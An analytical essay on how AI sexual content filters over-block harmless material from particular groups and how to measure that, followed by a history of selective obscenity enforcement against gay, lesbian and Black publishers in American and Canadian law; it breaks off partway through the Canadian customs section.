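# Whose community standards AI sexual content filters encode, and who gets over-blocked

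## What sexual content filters do and how over-blocking is counted

A sexual content filter is any automated step that removes, refuses, hides or demotes material because a program has classed it as sexual. Social media companies filter what people post, while AI companies filter training data, user requests and model outputs. The unwanted material is usually labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"). There are serious reasons for filtering. For example, LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images, went offline after thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse were found in it.

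Filters also block material that breaks no rule, and some rules restrict one group more than another. Both count as over-blocking, a problem older than computers. Obscenity law, which lets a state ban some sexual material, has long relied on "community standards", meaning what an average member of the community tolerates, and states often enforced it against gay and lesbian publishers. Filters also apply someone's standard. Counting can partly show whose harmless material they block, but the counts are easy to misread.

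### Where a filter can act

Filters can be applied first to the training data, before a model exists. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) lists several image collections whose makers used a classifier (a trained model that scores items for a category) to remove suspect pictures. Nobody receives a refusal at this stage, so nobody complains, but the resulting model is trained on fewer pictures of some kinds of people. MSCOCO, a widely used collection, already holds 2.22 times as many pictures of men as of women, and a filter that wrongly discards pictures of women more often would widen that gap.

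Once a model is in use, a filter can check the user's request and the model's output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes both. A language model first refuses requests that seem to break the company's policy. A second model then inspects any text and pictures that reach the image generator, and the finished image before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available image generator, has a cruder output check, which replaces a flagged picture with a black rectangle.

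Uploads are the fourth place where filters act. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs users' comments through its safety models along with prompts, video frames and audio transcripts. The last place is ranking, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. Companies call this downranking, and users often call it shadowbanning. It is the hardest kind of filtering to study from outside, because the post stays up and its author may never learn it was downranked. Downranking can still reduce the income of artists who depend on their audience, a concern that Leu and colleagues raise about automated moderation generally.

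Companies stack these checks, which catches more forbidden images but also blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images of all kinds. In the standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The image check caught 87.3% of those and the prompt check 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, which left 27 images. A harmless request, however, gets through only if every check passes it. If two checks each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop almost 4%.

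Neither system card can settle whether anything like that happens in OpenAI's products, because both tests used only prompts meant to break the rules. In the 2.5 card's test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it covers, 89.1% of sexual prompts ended in a block and 10.4% in a harmless image. For hateful prompts, 11.9% ended in a block and 87.7% in a harmless image. So an innocent request that the system mistakes for a sexual one is probably refused, while one mistaken for a hateful request might produce a toned-down picture.

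### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers produce a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter acts. Leu and colleagues examined three image classifiers. One gives each picture five scores, for "sexy", "neutral", "porn", "hentai" and "drawings", and the picture counts as NSFW if the "porn" score exceeds 0.7. Another gives a single score, also with a cut-off of 0.7. The third measures how close a picture is to 17 NSFW concepts, whose wording its makers have not disclosed.

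Suppose a filter gives a photograph of a swimmer a score of 0.65 and a pornographic photograph 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 sorts them correctly, but 0.6 blocks both and 0.8 allows both. Real scores for acceptable and pornographic images overlap, so any threshold will block some acceptable images or let some pornography through, and whoever sets it must decide which error to tolerate. Some newer designs leave that decision to the customer. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model of the same name that gives a continuous risk score to suit stricter or looser settings.

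OpenAI's free moderation service gives outside developers both scores and yes-or-no flags. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the "sexual" category as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or promoting sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness. On text, this category has the best result of the thirteen, 0.950 out of 1 on a measure that summarises performance over all thresholds. That figure is of little use for judging over-blocking at the threshold actually in force, and the document gives no error rates for separate groups of people. Thresholds also differ between categories, so Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, had to work out each threshold and divide the scores by it before comparing them.

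A newer kind of filter takes the written rule as part of its input. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models by giving them the social network Bluesky's guidelines and written descriptions of labels, including one for explicit imagery, one for suggestive poses or partial nudity, and one for sexual cartoons. Changing such a filter's standard can be as simple as editing a paragraph. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, its own model of this kind.

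None of this means that the scores are noise. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image-editing systems and found that GPT let through 60.4% of the safe images in its sexual category and 14.8% of the unsafe ones. For hateful images the two figures were 65.9% and 68.1%, so the system barely reacted to what was in the picture. Filters recognise sexual imagery better than most other things they look for. (The 39.6% of safe images that failed to get through is not a clean count of mistakes, since an editing request also contains an instruction, which may be the reason for a refusal.)

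### Counting mistakes by group

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as sexual, and its false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking items that it misses. A filter that blocks nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so that rate means little without some idea of the false negative rate. Leu and colleagues nevertheless measured only false positives, because reliable collections of NSFW images were lacking and downloading and keeping such material raised ethical problems.

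To see who bears the mistakes, an auditor computes the rate separately for each group. In the notation of Proebsting and colleagues, the false positive rate for group i is

FPR(i) = P(flagged | harmless, group i),

the probability that the filter flags an item, given that the item is harmless and belongs to group i. What "belongs to" means varies. Proebsting and colleagues sorted texts by the people they were about, which is a different thing from who wrote them. Leu and colleagues relied on annotators' impressions of the gender, skin tone and age of the people in a picture, and kept only pictures in which everyone matched.

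The rate of over-blocking matters more than the raw count. In an invented example, a filter screens 100,000 harmless posts, 10,000 from group A and 90,000 from group B.

| Group | Harmless posts | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate | Ratio to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 3.1 |
| B | 90,000 | 900 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Both | 100,000 | 1,300 | 1.3% | 1.0 |

A harmless post from A is four times as likely to be blocked as one from B, even though more than two thirds of the wrongly blocked posts are B's. A platform could truthfully report only B's share, and a reader might then conclude that B is the group treated unfairly.

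The share of removals that were mistaken is also misleading. If the filter also correctly blocks 3,600 posts from A and 900 from B, then 10% of A's removals and 50% of B's are wrong. B again looks worse off, but only because A posts more material that breaks the rule. Counting only harmless items avoids this problem, which is one reason Proebsting and colleagues built their measures that way.

Over-blocking rates are unreliable for groups that appear in few texts. One of the collections Proebsting and colleagues used, drawn from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, had only one text tagged as being about straight people. They pooled the collections and reported confidence intervals.

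### Difference or ratio

There are two common ways to compare these rates. One is to subtract them, which gives a difference of 3 percentage points between A and B. The other is to divide each group's rate by the overall rate, which gives 4 divided by 1.3, or about 3.1, for A and about 0.8 for B. A ratio of 1 means that a group's rate equals the overall rate. Proebsting and colleagues use the ratio.

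The choice of measure can determine whether a filter looks fair. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of false positive rates of 2% and 1%. The difference is only one percentage point, but one group's rate is twice the other's. The paper also shows that the proportional gap, defined as one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, equals the difference divided by the larger rate. For A and B, this is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. Since no rate exceeds 1, the proportional gap is never smaller than the difference. A limit on the proportional gap therefore limits the difference too, but a filter can meet a strict limit on the difference and still have a very large proportional gap.

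This matters most when rates are low. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also argues for ratios, because differences understate inequality when the harm is rare. The preference for differences seems to be partly habit. When Yeh and colleagues asked five sets of researchers why they had used the difference, all five said that earlier work had used it.

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015), however, advises against using ratios at all, because they react strongly to unequal group sizes and to how common the outcome is, which makes them hard to interpret. If the rates in the invented example stay at 4% and 1% but the group sizes are swapped, A has 90,000 harmless posts and B has 10,000. The overall rate then rises to 3.7%, and A's ratio to it falls from 3.1 to about 1.1, because A's posts now make up most of the average. A harmless post from A is still four times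 as likely to be blocked as one from B. Dividing A's rate directly by B's avoids this effect of group size.

Ratios also exaggerate small differences. Wrongly blocking two posts in 100,000 rather than one gives a ratio of 2, though the difference is only one post in 100,000. Ratios can also mislead when used to compare filters. On film, television and similar texts, Proebsting and colleagues found a ratio of 5.05 for OpenAI's flags on text about men and 2.96 for Anthropic's, counting flags for violence and other categories as well as sex. Anthropic's filter still blocked more of the harmless text about men, about 25% against roughly 15%, because its overall rate was higher.

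A ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The filter lets through 96% of A's harmless posts and 99% of B's, a ratio of 0.97, which is close to equality. Comparing the shares blocked, 4% and 1%, gave a factor of four from the same data. The 0.97 would pass the "four-fifths rule", a guideline from American employment practice that treats a selection rate below 80% of the best-treated group's as a warning sign. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that fairness software has adopted this cut-off without the legal detail around it.

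Sexual content filters often have false positive rates of a few per cent or less, so the ratio between two groups' rates seems a better main measure than the difference. Yeh and colleagues also lean towards the ratio but prefer to report both. If an auditor publishes each group's rate and size, readers can calculate either measure.

### A misapplied rule and an unequal rule

All these formulas contain the word "harmless", so someone has to decide which items are harmless. People who object to a removal may be disputing either the filter's accuracy or the rule it enforces. A woman whose holiday photograph is removed under a ban on pornography may well accept the ban but complain that the filter misapplied it. If a site allows images of a man and a woman kissing but bans images of two men kissing, a man whose picture is removed under that ban is complaining about the rule, since the filter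 applied it correctly.

If that second rule is added to the invented example and group A posts 1,000 more pictures of men kissing, the filter blocks all of them. If the auditor takes the company's own labels as the truth, those pictures count as violations and are left out of the calculation, so A's false positive rate stays at 4%. If the auditor instead uses a standard that treats all kisses alike, A has 11,000 harmless posts, of which the filter blocked 1,400, and the rate is 12.7%. B's is still 1%. If the company's engineers quietly let the kissing pictures through, the filter would score worse on the first audit, with 1,000 new false negatives, because that kind of audit can find only misapplied rules.

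Proebsting and colleagues used both kinds of ground truth. One of their collections came from OpenAI, with labels that follow OpenAI's own categories. For summaries of films and television episodes, they used age ratings, and counted anything rated suitable for a 13- or 14-year-old as text that no filter should block. They chose the ratings to see where private filters depart from widely shared norms, but people set those standards too. Leu and colleagues treated every picture in their test collections as safe, though they conceded that what counts as NSFW varies with culture and context.

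Using an outside standard alone has the opposite weakness, because it gives a count of 1,400 blocked posts without showing why the filter blocked them. Labelling the same posts by both the company's rule and the outside standard separates the 400 that better engineering might unblock from the 1,000 that would stay blocked unless the company changed its rule.

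## Obscenity law in the United States and whom it was used against

American courts have argued since the nineteenth century about whose reaction makes a work obscene. They took their first answer from an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), about a pamphlet that accused Catholic priests of using confession to encourage sexual degradation. The judge asked whether the pamphlet tended to "deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" if they came across it. Courts therefore judged a work by its effect on the most susceptible likely reader, in practice often a child. The publisher's motive made no difference, and courts could condemn a whole book for a few bad pages.

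In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which the anti-vice campaigner Anthony Comstock had lobbied for. It made mailing obscene publications a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the Post Office could refuse to carry them. Federal judges soon used the *Hicklin* test to decide what was obscene under the Act.

A book with hardly any sex in it could fail this test. Ball's *Obscenity, Morality, and the First Amendment* gives the example of *The Well of Loneliness*, Radclyffe Hall's novel about a lesbian. In 1929 a New York magistrate let the prosecution go ahead, complaining that Hall presented love between women as no less worthy than "the affection between normal beings". He thought her literary skill made the book more harmful, since it might corrupt a better class of reader. Lawyers call this thematic obscenity, meaning that the offence lies in approving of a relationship,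 however little sex the author describes. A three-judge panel cleared the novel by two votes to one.

Learned Hand, a trial judge in New York, applied the *Hicklin* test in 1913 but objected that society would hardly accept for itself the limits needed by "the weakest of its members". The Supreme Court replaced the test in *Roth v. United States* (1957). A work was now obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that its dominant theme appealed to "prurient interest", roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The Court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but also that sex and obscenity are different things. Ball points out that "community standards" was the liberal option at the time, because a whole community is harder to shock than its most impressionable member.

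The justices then failed to agree on what *Roth* required. From 1967 they reversed 31 convictions without any shared reasoning, whenever at least five of them, each using a private test, thought the material protected. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) ended that practice, by five votes to four, with a test in three parts that still applies:

- Would the average person, by contemporary community standards, find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest?
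- Does it show or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines?
- Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions. Jurors judge the first two by the standards of their own community. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that the third depends on what a reasonable person would find, not on local standards.

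### Which community

Chief Justice Burger, who wrote *Miller*, thought the country too big and too diverse for a single standard of offensiveness. He saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas or New York City tolerated. He also accepted that two juries might disagree about the same item. That was already happening in 1963, when the California Supreme Court opened *Zeitlin v. Arnebergh* by remarking that Henry Miller's novel *Tropic of Cancer* was obscene in some places and not in others.

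Justice Brennan had warned in 1964 that sellers would not risk prison to find out what each town prohibited, so books would disappear even from places that would have allowed them. Burger replied that a national standard would also remove material from tolerant places if the nation as a whole disapproved of it. Both objections seem sound, but local standards do more of the damage Brennan described as distributors lose control over where copies go.

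Appeals courts can overturn a local jury's obscenity verdict. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction of a cinema manager in Albany, Georgia, who had shown the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge*. The Court held that jurors do not have unlimited discretion to decide what is patently offensive, and that nudity alone does not qualify. On the same day, in *Hamling v. United States*, the Court also allowed local standards in federal prosecutions.

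Online publishers have much less control over where their material goes than Burger's answer assumed. A website's owner cannot easily keep pages out of one strict county, so if local standards apply online, the strictest community might decide what everyone can read. For that reason, an appeals court blocked the Child Online Protection Act, a federal law meant to keep commercial websites from showing minors sexual material. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), holding that reliance on community standards did not by itself make the law unconstitutional. The justices split over why, and two of them wanted a national standard for the internet.

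The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted a national standard in *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), a case about pornographic spam. It still upheld the convictions because the law had been unsettled at the time of the trial. A year later, the appeals court covering Florida, Georgia and Alabama declined to adopt the national standard. An American website can therefore face different definitions of "community" depending on where prosecutors bring the case.

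### Who gets to choose

Marvin Miller's case began when he mailed five unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books and a film to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California. The manager opened the envelope with his mother beside him, and they called the police. If they had thrown the brochures away, that envelope would not have led to a case. Enforcement that starts with complaints depends on what offends the people who complain, which may have little to do with how explicit the material is.

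Post Office and customs officials could act without receiving a complaint. According to Queer Digital's *Indecency, Obscenity, and Queer Voices Online*, postal authorities often decided in practice what "obscene" meant. They could hold a shipment and leave the publisher to sue for its release. (Canadian customs officers later had a similar power, under a test based on harm.) Prosecutors chose which dealers to charge and, in federal mail cases, could often choose between charging them where the parcel was mailed and where it arrived.

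In *Miller*, the state's expert who told jurors what their community tolerated was a police officer who specialised in obscenity offences. He had carried out a statewide survey and testified as an expert 26 times in the previous year. The Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with this. Appeal judges could correct a bad verdict, but only if the defendant had the money and patience to appeal.

Constitutional law has a doctrine for rules that leave so much to officials. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), about a protest near a school, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for striking down vague laws. People cannot tell what is forbidden; police, judges and juries end up making policy case by case, which invites arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement; and speakers keep well clear of the uncertain line, giving up lawful speech as well. (The city's noise ordinance survived the test.)

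Burger dealt with the first of these a year later. He wrote that dealers in "hard core" material would have fair notice because states now had to define the forbidden conduct, and that a few marginal cases did not make a law too vague. This reasoning has little bearing on discriminatory enforcement, since a dealer may know that an item is risky and still have no idea whether the police will pick his shop or the one next door. Brennan, dissenting, had given up on defining obscenity. He argued that nobody could be certain a work was obscene until five justices had said so.

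### The case of *ONE*

Almost all of these officials dealt with *ONE*, a magazine for gay men and lesbians founded in Los Angeles in 1953. By Ball's account, FBI agents were reading it within three months, and that August the Post Office held an issue with the cover line "Homosexual Marriage?" for three weeks before finding it mailable. The editors then asked their unpaid lawyer, Eric Julber, to read everything before publication, and he had them cut passages of Walt Whitman's poetry from an article.

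Readers complained that the magazine was tame, so Julber explained his rules in the October 1954 issue. A writer could say "John was my friend for a year" but not "That night we made mad love". Fictional characters could not hold hands or rub knees. Julber believed that material acceptable about a man and a woman would count as obscene if it were about two men, and that officials were somewhat easier on lesbians. His rules are an example of speakers staying well within what they thought the law allowed, but the Post Office still refused to carry about 600 copies of that issue.

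Officials objected to a story, a poem and an advertisement. In the story, "Sappho Remembered", a woman of twenty turns down her boyfriend's proposal and stays with an older woman. The physical contact in the story includes pressed knees in the back of a car and a caress of the temple. The poem mocked British peers caught having sex with men and warned readers to avoid London's public toilets. The advertisement was for a Swiss gay magazine, *The Circle*.

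The publisher sued and lost twice. In the Ninth Circuit's *One v. K Olesen* (1957), the judges called the story "nothing more than cheap pornography calculated to promote lesbianism". They took their standard from the "great majority" and refused to adjust it for a "hardened or weakened minority". They found the advertisement harmless on its face but its purpose suspect, because it told homosexuals where to find more such material. The court would overturn the postmaster's decision only if it was arbitrary or had no reasonable grounds.

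The Ninth Circuit rejected the magazine's claim of unequal treatment because the statute covered all obscene matter, whoever mailed it. But the judges had just faulted a story because its heroine gave up what they called a normal married life. Read that way, a neutral statute lets a heterosexual love story end happily but not a lesbian one. Ball notes that the issue contained no explicit description of a sexual act, and concludes that the court was really punishing the theme.

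In January 1958, more than three years after the seizure, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's decision without hearing argument. Its ruling in *One, Incorporated, v. Olesen* (1958) cites *Roth* and gives no other explanation. *Roth* had come out four months after the Ninth Circuit's decision, so the lower court had used older definitions of obscenity. Ball infers that the justices found too little sex in the magazine, or enough social value, or both, but admits that nobody is likely to find out.

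### Male nudes and "deviant" readers

*ONE* had little sexual content, so its victory did not settle how courts would treat gay erotica. Herman Lynn Womack published "physique" magazines full of photographs of nearly naked men, and in March 1960 postal officials stopped 405 copies. They and the lower courts reasoned that the magazines would bore the average person but arouse the average homosexual, and that obscenity should be judged by the average homosexual's reaction.

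The government wanted more than that. Ball reports that its brief argued for treating sexual material for gay men more strictly because it was more likely to lead to sex, and because sex between men was illegal. Lawyers for the United States were openly asking for an unequal rule, so officials' motives don't have to be inferred from a pattern of seizures.

In *Manual Enterprises, Inc. v. Day* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a Post Office ban on magazines of male nudes. Justice Harlan avoided the question of whose arousal counted. He wrote that material also had to be offensive on its face to be obscene, and that this federal law required a national standard for judging offensiveness. He called the magazines "dismally unpleasant, uncouth, and tawdry" and their readers "unfortunate", but thought the photographs no more objectionable than many female nudes that society tolerated. Any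 test of unequal treatment needs this comparison between similar pictures that differ in the sex of the model. Only one other justice joined Harlan's opinion, while three others voted to reverse because they thought the Post Office had no authority to ban the magazines.

In *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), Edward Mishkin argued that the cheap books he sold about sadomasochism, fetishism and homosexuality could not be obscene because they would disgust the average person instead of arousing him. The Court disagreed. It held that it was enough for material aimed at a "clearly defined deviant sexual group" to appeal to the prurient interest of that group's members, and *Miller* kept this exception.

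The rule had a fair reason behind it, since it stopped sellers from escaping the law by specialising in unusual tastes. But it also means that a gay magazine is judged prurient by whether it arouses gay men, and offensive by the standards of the wider community. For ordinary heterosexual pornography, the same public is the measure of both, and jurors may be more forgiving of a picture whose appeal they understand. No one seems to have measured how often this affected verdicts.

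### Race

The best-known dispute over race in obscenity law concerns 2 Live Crew, a Black rap group from Miami. In June 1990 a federal judge in Florida declared their album *As Nasty As They Wanna Be* obscene, relying largely on his own knowledge of local standards. That autumn one jury convicted a record-shop owner for selling the album, and another acquitted members of the group who had performed songs from it. An appeals court reversed the judge's ruling in 1992 because the sheriff had offered no evidence except the recording, while the group's witnesses had testified to its artistic value. The court held that a judge could not decide the album lacked such value simply by listening to it.

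Defenders of the group heard Black traditions of boasting and ritual insult in lyrics that the judge considered merely filthy. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who also condemned the album's treatment of women, pointed out that the authorities had left white performers such as the comedian Andrew Dice Clay alone. This suggests that race influenced enforcement, but a single comparison does not rule out other explanations, including how explicit the album was and how a particular sheriff chose his targets.

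A less famous case offers more direct evidence. *Seeing It, Knowing It* (Glazer, 2009) describes a 1991 federal case against Knight-Time, a large pornography company. The search warrant covered every "interracial and all black" video. The company objected that the government was using race to choose what to prosecute, and those videos dropped out of the case. The account comes from Paul Abramson, a psychologist who testified as an expert in the case, and it concerns only one warrant, but the warrant's wording is hard to explain unless race influenced the search.

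### What communities actually tolerated

In studies published in 1991 and 1995, Daniel Linz, Edward Donnerstein and colleagues tested whether sexually explicit material charged as obscene violated community standards. One study took place in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and the other in western Tennessee. The researchers showed local adults material from actual prosecutions and asked them the legal questions of whether it appealed to a shameful or morbid interest in sex and whether it went beyond what the community would tolerate. Majorities answered no. The Tennessee participants objected more to violent "slasher" films, which obscenity law does not cover.

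People who agree to watch pornography for a study are probably more tolerant than those who refuse, so the studies may have overestimated tolerance. They also covered only two counties, which may not represent the country. Still, the method is better than asking a judge or a policeman what local people think. The results suggest that prosecutors applied their own standards, or those of the people who complained, and called them the community's. The studies were not designed to compare tolerance of gay and straight material, so they don't show whether prosecutors were stricter with one than the other.

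### Was enforcement selective?

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to one group but not to others who engage in comparable conduct. Proving it requires comparing rates, such as the share of gay magazines on sale that led to an arrest and the share of equally explicit straight magazines that did. Complete counts are scarce, so the evidence comes mostly from court opinions, trial records and historians' research, each of which gives a different impression.

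Many defendants sold heterosexual material. Miller's brochures mainly showed men and women together. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, an Atlanta court convicted Larry Flynt, publisher of *Hustler*, on eleven obscenity charges in 1979 and fined him $27,500. Censors applied thematic obscenity to depictions of heterosexual adultery as well as lesbianism. New York's censors refused a licence to a film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* for presenting adultery as acceptable, until the Supreme Court held in 1959 that a state could not ban the film for advocating an idea.

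McDonald (2008), in *If Obscenity Were to Discriminate*, disputes an earlier essay by Glazer. He argues that the *Miller* test does not mention sexual orientation, that modern prosecutions are rare, and that the opinions she cites do not show judges convicting because the sex was gay. In one of them, an Ohio court condemned a video with both gay and straight couples, stressing its sadomasochism. In another, Nebraska's courts found three of the 22 images on display in a gay bar obscene. Nebraska's law listed homosexuality among the acts that could be obscene, but it also listed sexual intercourse, and McDonald reads it as a "shotgun" list aimed at everything.

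I give that argument less weight for the Nebraska law than he does. The legislature singled out homosexuality by listing it separately from intercourse, even if the judges ignored the word.

 

Glazer answers that bias against gay material would not show up in reported opinions. Prosecutors want to win, so they pick material that will make jurors uncomfortable, and sex between men often does. Jurors give no reasons for their verdicts, and the legal test does not require them to separate disgust at explicit sex from disgust at gay sex. The argument is plausible, but it makes the claim of bias very hard to disprove.

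One Los Angeles trial allows a closer comparison. Prosecutors charged a bookseller named Smith with sixteen counts of obscenity, and Ball notes that the jury convicted him on only one, for a lesbian pulp novel called *Sweeter than Life*. Having the same jurors judge every count rules out many other explanations, though the novel may also have been the most explicit of the works involved. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1959 because the law did not require proof that Smith knew what was in the book.

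Higher courts often sided with gay publishers, and not only in the two famous cases. In 1967 a federal judge in Minneapolis acquitted two men who had mailed magazines with full-frontal male nudes. Other defendants lost. In 1963 an appeals court upheld the convictions of a couple who ran a pen-pal club through which men exchanged nude photographs. In *The Clearly Obscene and the Queerly Obscene*, a history of Cold War Los Angeles, Strub (2008) accepts that case law alone might suggest gay and lesbian works won more often than they lost. He argues that the constant charges were still harmful because they led the public to equate homosexuality with obscenity.

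The material losses support him. According to the historian David Johnson, whom Ball cites, almost every publisher and photographer connected with physique magazines faced arrest and trial at some point. A count of final convictions leaves out those arrests, the held shipments, and whatever editors like Julber cut in advance. Strub adds that the police also used charges against straight films and publications as cover for breaking up gay gathering places, so some cases that look heterosexual on paper may need to be counted as actions against gay people.

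The claim of selective enforcement looks well founded for the 1950s and early 1960s, because officials and judges put the double standard in writing. The evidence is much thinner after *Miller*, and the claim about race rests on a handful of episodes in any period.

In her earlier essay, Glazer also searched Google Images for "having sex" at three filter settings and looked at the first twenty results each time. The strict setting returned four pictures of sex and the moderate setting returned eight, all heterosexual. With the filter off, there were twelve, four of them gay. McDonald objects that the gay pictures may have been more explicit. Glazer's test cannot rule that out, because it used so few images and did not match them for explicitness.

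## Canada's harm test and the seizure of gay and lesbian books

Canadian judges also started from *Hicklin*. In 1959 Parliament replaced that test with a definition under which a publication is obscene if one of its main characteristics is the "undue exploitation of sex", alone or combined with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. Judges decided what was "undue" by asking what the country as a whole would tolerate. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada explained that the question is what Canadians would not tolerate other Canadians seeing, which differs from taste because people may let others watch a film they would never watch themselves. The legal scholar Moon points out that a judge needs no evidence of public attitudes and may rely on personal knowledge of them.

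### Harm in place of morals

In 1987 Donald Butler opened a shop in Winnipeg that sold and rented hard-core videos. Police seized his stock twice, and prosecutors charged him with 250 offences. According to Robertson's *Obscenity* (1992), a briefing for Canada's Parliament, the trial judge convicted him on eight counts and an appeal court then convicted him on all 250.

Butler argued that the law violated the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which has guaranteed freedom of expression since 1982 but allows limits that the government can justify. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court agreed that the obscenity law restricted expression and held that enforcing conventional sexual morality could no longer justify it. However, the Court upheld the law as a justified way to prevent harm to society and ordered a new trial.

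In the main opinion, Justice Sopinka sorted pornography into three classes. *Obscenity and Pornography* (2001), a set of course readings from York University, reprints much of the opinion.

| Material | How courts should judge it |
|---|---|
| Explicit sex with violence or threats of violence | Almost always obscene |
| Explicit sex without violence that treats people in a degrading or dehumanising way | May be obscene, if the risk of harm is substantial |
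| Other explicit sex | Not obscene, unless the producers used children |

Sopinka defined harm as making people more likely to behave in anti-social ways, such as by leading men to mistreat women. Judges still had to measure material against the community's tolerance, but now the greater the risk of harm, the less they should assume Canadians would tolerate. A work was not obscene if it needed its sex scenes for a serious artistic purpose. Apparent consent did not make a degrading scene acceptable, and Sopinka thought it sometimes made the scene worse.

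This was a significant change for gay and lesbian publishers, at least in principle. "Sappho Remembered", the story that an American court called cheap pornography in 1957, contains no explicit sex and would fall outside all three classes, and approving of a lesbian relationship is not a harm in Sopinka's sense.

But the Court required very little proof of harm. Sopinka conceded that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to establish, and held that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension" of harm. Judges could infer the risk from the material itself. In *R. v. Mara* (1997), about sexual contact between dancers and customers in a tavern, the Court went further and wrote that where there is degradation, "the law infers harm simply from that". Once a judge finds a scene degrading, the prosecutor therefore has little left to prove, and the defendant can hardly rebut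 the inferred harm. Crerar, a lawyer, argues that *Butler* rests on judges' intuitions about an abstract community, and that lower courts reached inconsistent results because of this.

### Why some feminists preferred harm to decency

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in a 1984 essay, "Not a Moral Issue", that pornography is "an institution of gender inequality". In her account, it presents women as wanting to be dominated and makes that domination arousing. She argued that men then treat women as pornography depicts them, and that because men have more power, this depiction shapes women's lives whether or not it was ever accurate.

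Kathleen Mahoney, a Canadian legal scholar, distinguished this from older ideas of harm in 1985. Conservatives worried about the social order, while liberals looked for a direct injury to a particular person. Mahoney thought both missed the injury to women as a group. Pornography, she argued, undermines women's credibility on a massive scale, which makes it harder for them to win equal pay or a place in public life. She held that this argument works even if nobody can trace an assault to a particular film.

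On this view, decency is a poor criterion because it rules out explicit sex between equals and may permit contempt for women that most viewers find unremarkable. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a Canadian feminist group, intervened in the case, according to its *R. v. Butler (1992)*. It defended the obscenity law on grounds of equality, and the Court adopted much of that reasoning.

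An awkward objection to MacKinnon's argument is that if pornography spreads an ideology of male supremacy, it looks like political speech, which constitutions usually protect most strongly. An American appeals court took that view in 1985 when it struck down an Indianapolis ordinance based on MacKinnon's ideas. It reasoned that the harm she described only showed how powerful speech can be. The American scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1986 that protection should depend on the speaker's purpose and on how the message works. He said pornography's purpose is arousal and that it persuades without argument.

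Her theory also concerns what men do to women, so it is unclear what it implies about pornography made by and for lesbians.

### Glad Day Bookshop

About two months after *Butler*, Toronto police seized *Bad Attitude*, an American lesbian magazine, from Glad Day, the city's gay and lesbian bookshop. In the story at issue, a fantasy, a woman surprises a stranger in a shower and ties her up, and the stranger comes to enjoy it. In 1993 a judge convicted the shop and its owner. He reasoned that most people would see the danger if the attacker were a man, and that the risk was the same with a woman.

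A story about a man who did this to a woman might well have counted as obscene too. But the judge's comparison made men's power over women irrelevant, and the feminist case for the law depended on that power. The case also doesn't show whether the police would have acted against an equally rough heterosexual story in an ordinary shop.

Another Glad Day case is harder to defend. Customs had stopped several gay men's publications bound for the shop, and in July 1992 an Ontario judge upheld the bans under *Butler*. Some of the sex they depicted was consensual and nonviolent, which should have put it in the third class, but the judge found it degrading, partly because the men were having casual encounters without any real relationship. The Supreme Court had ruled out a very similar moral objection five months earlier.

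### Little Sister's and the customs officers

Little Sister's Book and Art Emporium opened in Vancouver in 1983. Canada had few gay publishers, so the shop imported most of its stock from the United States. From about 1985, customs officers detained, banned or destroyed hundreds of its books and magazines.

The officers were supposed to apply the same definition of obscenity as a criminal court, but they used a procedure designed for ordinary goods. BCCLA's *Appellant's Factum* (1999), the brief that the shop and a civil liberties group filed with the Supreme Court, describes this procedure. Officers had more than 14,000 tariff codes to apply. An importer who disagreed with a decision had to ask Customs to reconsider twice before going to court, and some reviews took more than a year. The same rules covered margarine and second-hand mattresses. Importers had no formal way to show an officer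 that a book had literary merit.

Officers used an internal memorandum to decide what to stop. In 1992 the Department of Justice advised Customs that depictions of anal penetration were not obscene in themselves. Customs did not correct the memorandum until 24 September 1994, days before the shop's lawsuit came to trial.

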